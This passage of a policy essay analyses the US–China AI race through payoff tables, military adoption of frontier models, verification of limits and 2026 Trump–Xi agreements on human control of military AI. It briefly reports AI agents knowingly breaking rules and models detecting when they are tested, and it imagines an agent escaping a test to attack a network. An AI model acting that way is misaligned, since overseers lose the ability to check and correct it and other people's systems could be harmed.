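If racing raises America's chance to 85% but the risk of losing control to 15%, the value is

0.85 × (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40) = 77.4.

The two effects nearly cancel. If racing raised the risk only to 7%, the value would be 84.6 and racing would be clearly better. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they show that someone can strongly prefer American leadership and still oppose a race.

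### What armed forces do with frontier models

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it began offering commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million staff. 周 cites foreign media reports that American forces used generative AI to help select targets in operations against Iran. This account is second-hand and does not show how much the AI influenced any decision.

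Evidence about Chinese forces' use of AI comes mainly from papers, tenders and prototypes. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. In 2025 Reuters found military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a self-driving support vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's model. None of this proves use in combat, but such proof could hardly exist, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

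Model quality does not seem to be the main limit on either side. The Chinese researchers used a small, old Llama model, although Meta had already published better ones, and trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. The Pentagon had access to Claude, one of the best models in the world, and then fell out with Anthropic over the terms of its use.

Armies also need time to buy equipment, connect it to their own data and train people to use it. Suppose American forces take 24 months to put a newly released model to use and Chinese forces take 12. If Chinese models are six months behind, Chinese forces will have the same ability 18 months after the American model's release, six months before American forces do. Similarly, in 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had better guns and armour, but Germany had put radios in its tanks, grouped them in divisions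 and trained their crews to work with aircraft.

Hacking is the main exception. An attacker can use a new model the day it becomes available, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

Military AI may also make war more likely, whoever has the better model. 青原 warns that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two governments could therefore each expect to win and decide to fight.

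### How rivalry affects safety

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A race would leave less time and money for this work and make cooperation between the two countries harder. Current alignment methods are already unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, and to models that can detect when they are being tested.

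Game theory offers a simple way to see why two governments might cut corners even though neither wants to. In this table, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for the United States and the second how good it is for China:

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual caution to any other outcome. If China is cautious, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from caution and 3 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 from caution and 2 from racing. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so either mutual caution or mutual racing can persist.

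Let p be the US government's estimate of the chance that China will be cautious. Caution is worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is better only if p is more than two-thirds, so two governments that both want caution could still race if each is only 60% sure that the other will be cautious.

Monitoring can help even if it changes nobody's intentions. If the United States could spot a Chinese sprint early and respond, it would lose less by being cautious alone. Raising the payoff for being cautious alone from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence it needs that China will also be cautious from two-thirds to a half.

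The table is wrong if a government wants victory more than mutual caution. Changing each 3 to a 5 makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does, which is known as a prisoner's dilemma. The table's payoffs for racing are too high if superintelligence would escape the control of anyone who built it, because even the winner would gain nothing. A government that understood this would have no reason to race.

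The table also treats each country as one player, although companies make most of the choices. If five companies each independently had a 90% chance of being cautious, the chance that all five would be is only about 59%. But the table probably exaggerates what America would lose by slowing down alone. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would have less to learn from once they caught up.

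Finally, safety is partly a shared good, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think solutions to alignment should be shared too.

Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, often argue that regulation would help China. Yet the administration took Anthropic's best models away from customers for 19 days over a security worry, when Chinese models were only months behind.

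### Proposals for limits

Rendall and colleagues review proposals including a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, an international regulator, and a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. The last resembles the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

Any such limit needs verification. Satellites can find a data centre the size of Huawei's Horinger, but smaller sites matter more each year. Epoch AI puts the fall in the cost of reaching a given test score at 13-fold a year. If the computation needed to train a model of given ability fell as fast, matching xAI's Grok 4 two years later would take only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train V3 on 2,048 chips. A treaty based on counting chips could therefore gain time, but its threshold would have to keep falling.

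More modest proposals start with information. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, argues that if one side refuses all limits, nobody has much reason to slow down alone. In an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, he proposes that China and the United States agree on red lines for loss of control and criminal misuse, beginning with ways to monitor and respond to incidents. 青原 would start with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are further from the dispute. Such projects might build trust, but they would do little to reassure either side about the other's frontier models.

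### What Trump and Xi have agreed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that Xi asked at the Beijing summit in May 2026 whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. The visit produced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise uncertain. In July a Chinese spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

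At the September summit in Washington, the two governments took a more concrete step, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American company's agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network, for example, Washington could use such a channel to explain that this was an accident. In its account of the talks, China added that the two sides could jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to Stan's (2026) *‘Always under human control’*. But Trump resisted Xi's call for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

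They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

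This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's plan in a few seconds, and Bessent did not define a "major" operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes, so most of what is public comes from the American side.

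The agreement may also change little in practice, since Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its main value would come from a shared definition or a way to check that both sides comply.

The chip dispute continued throughout. The new American rule on renting computing power abroad took effect the day the presidents met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes they left open. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding, and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20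 summit in Miami.
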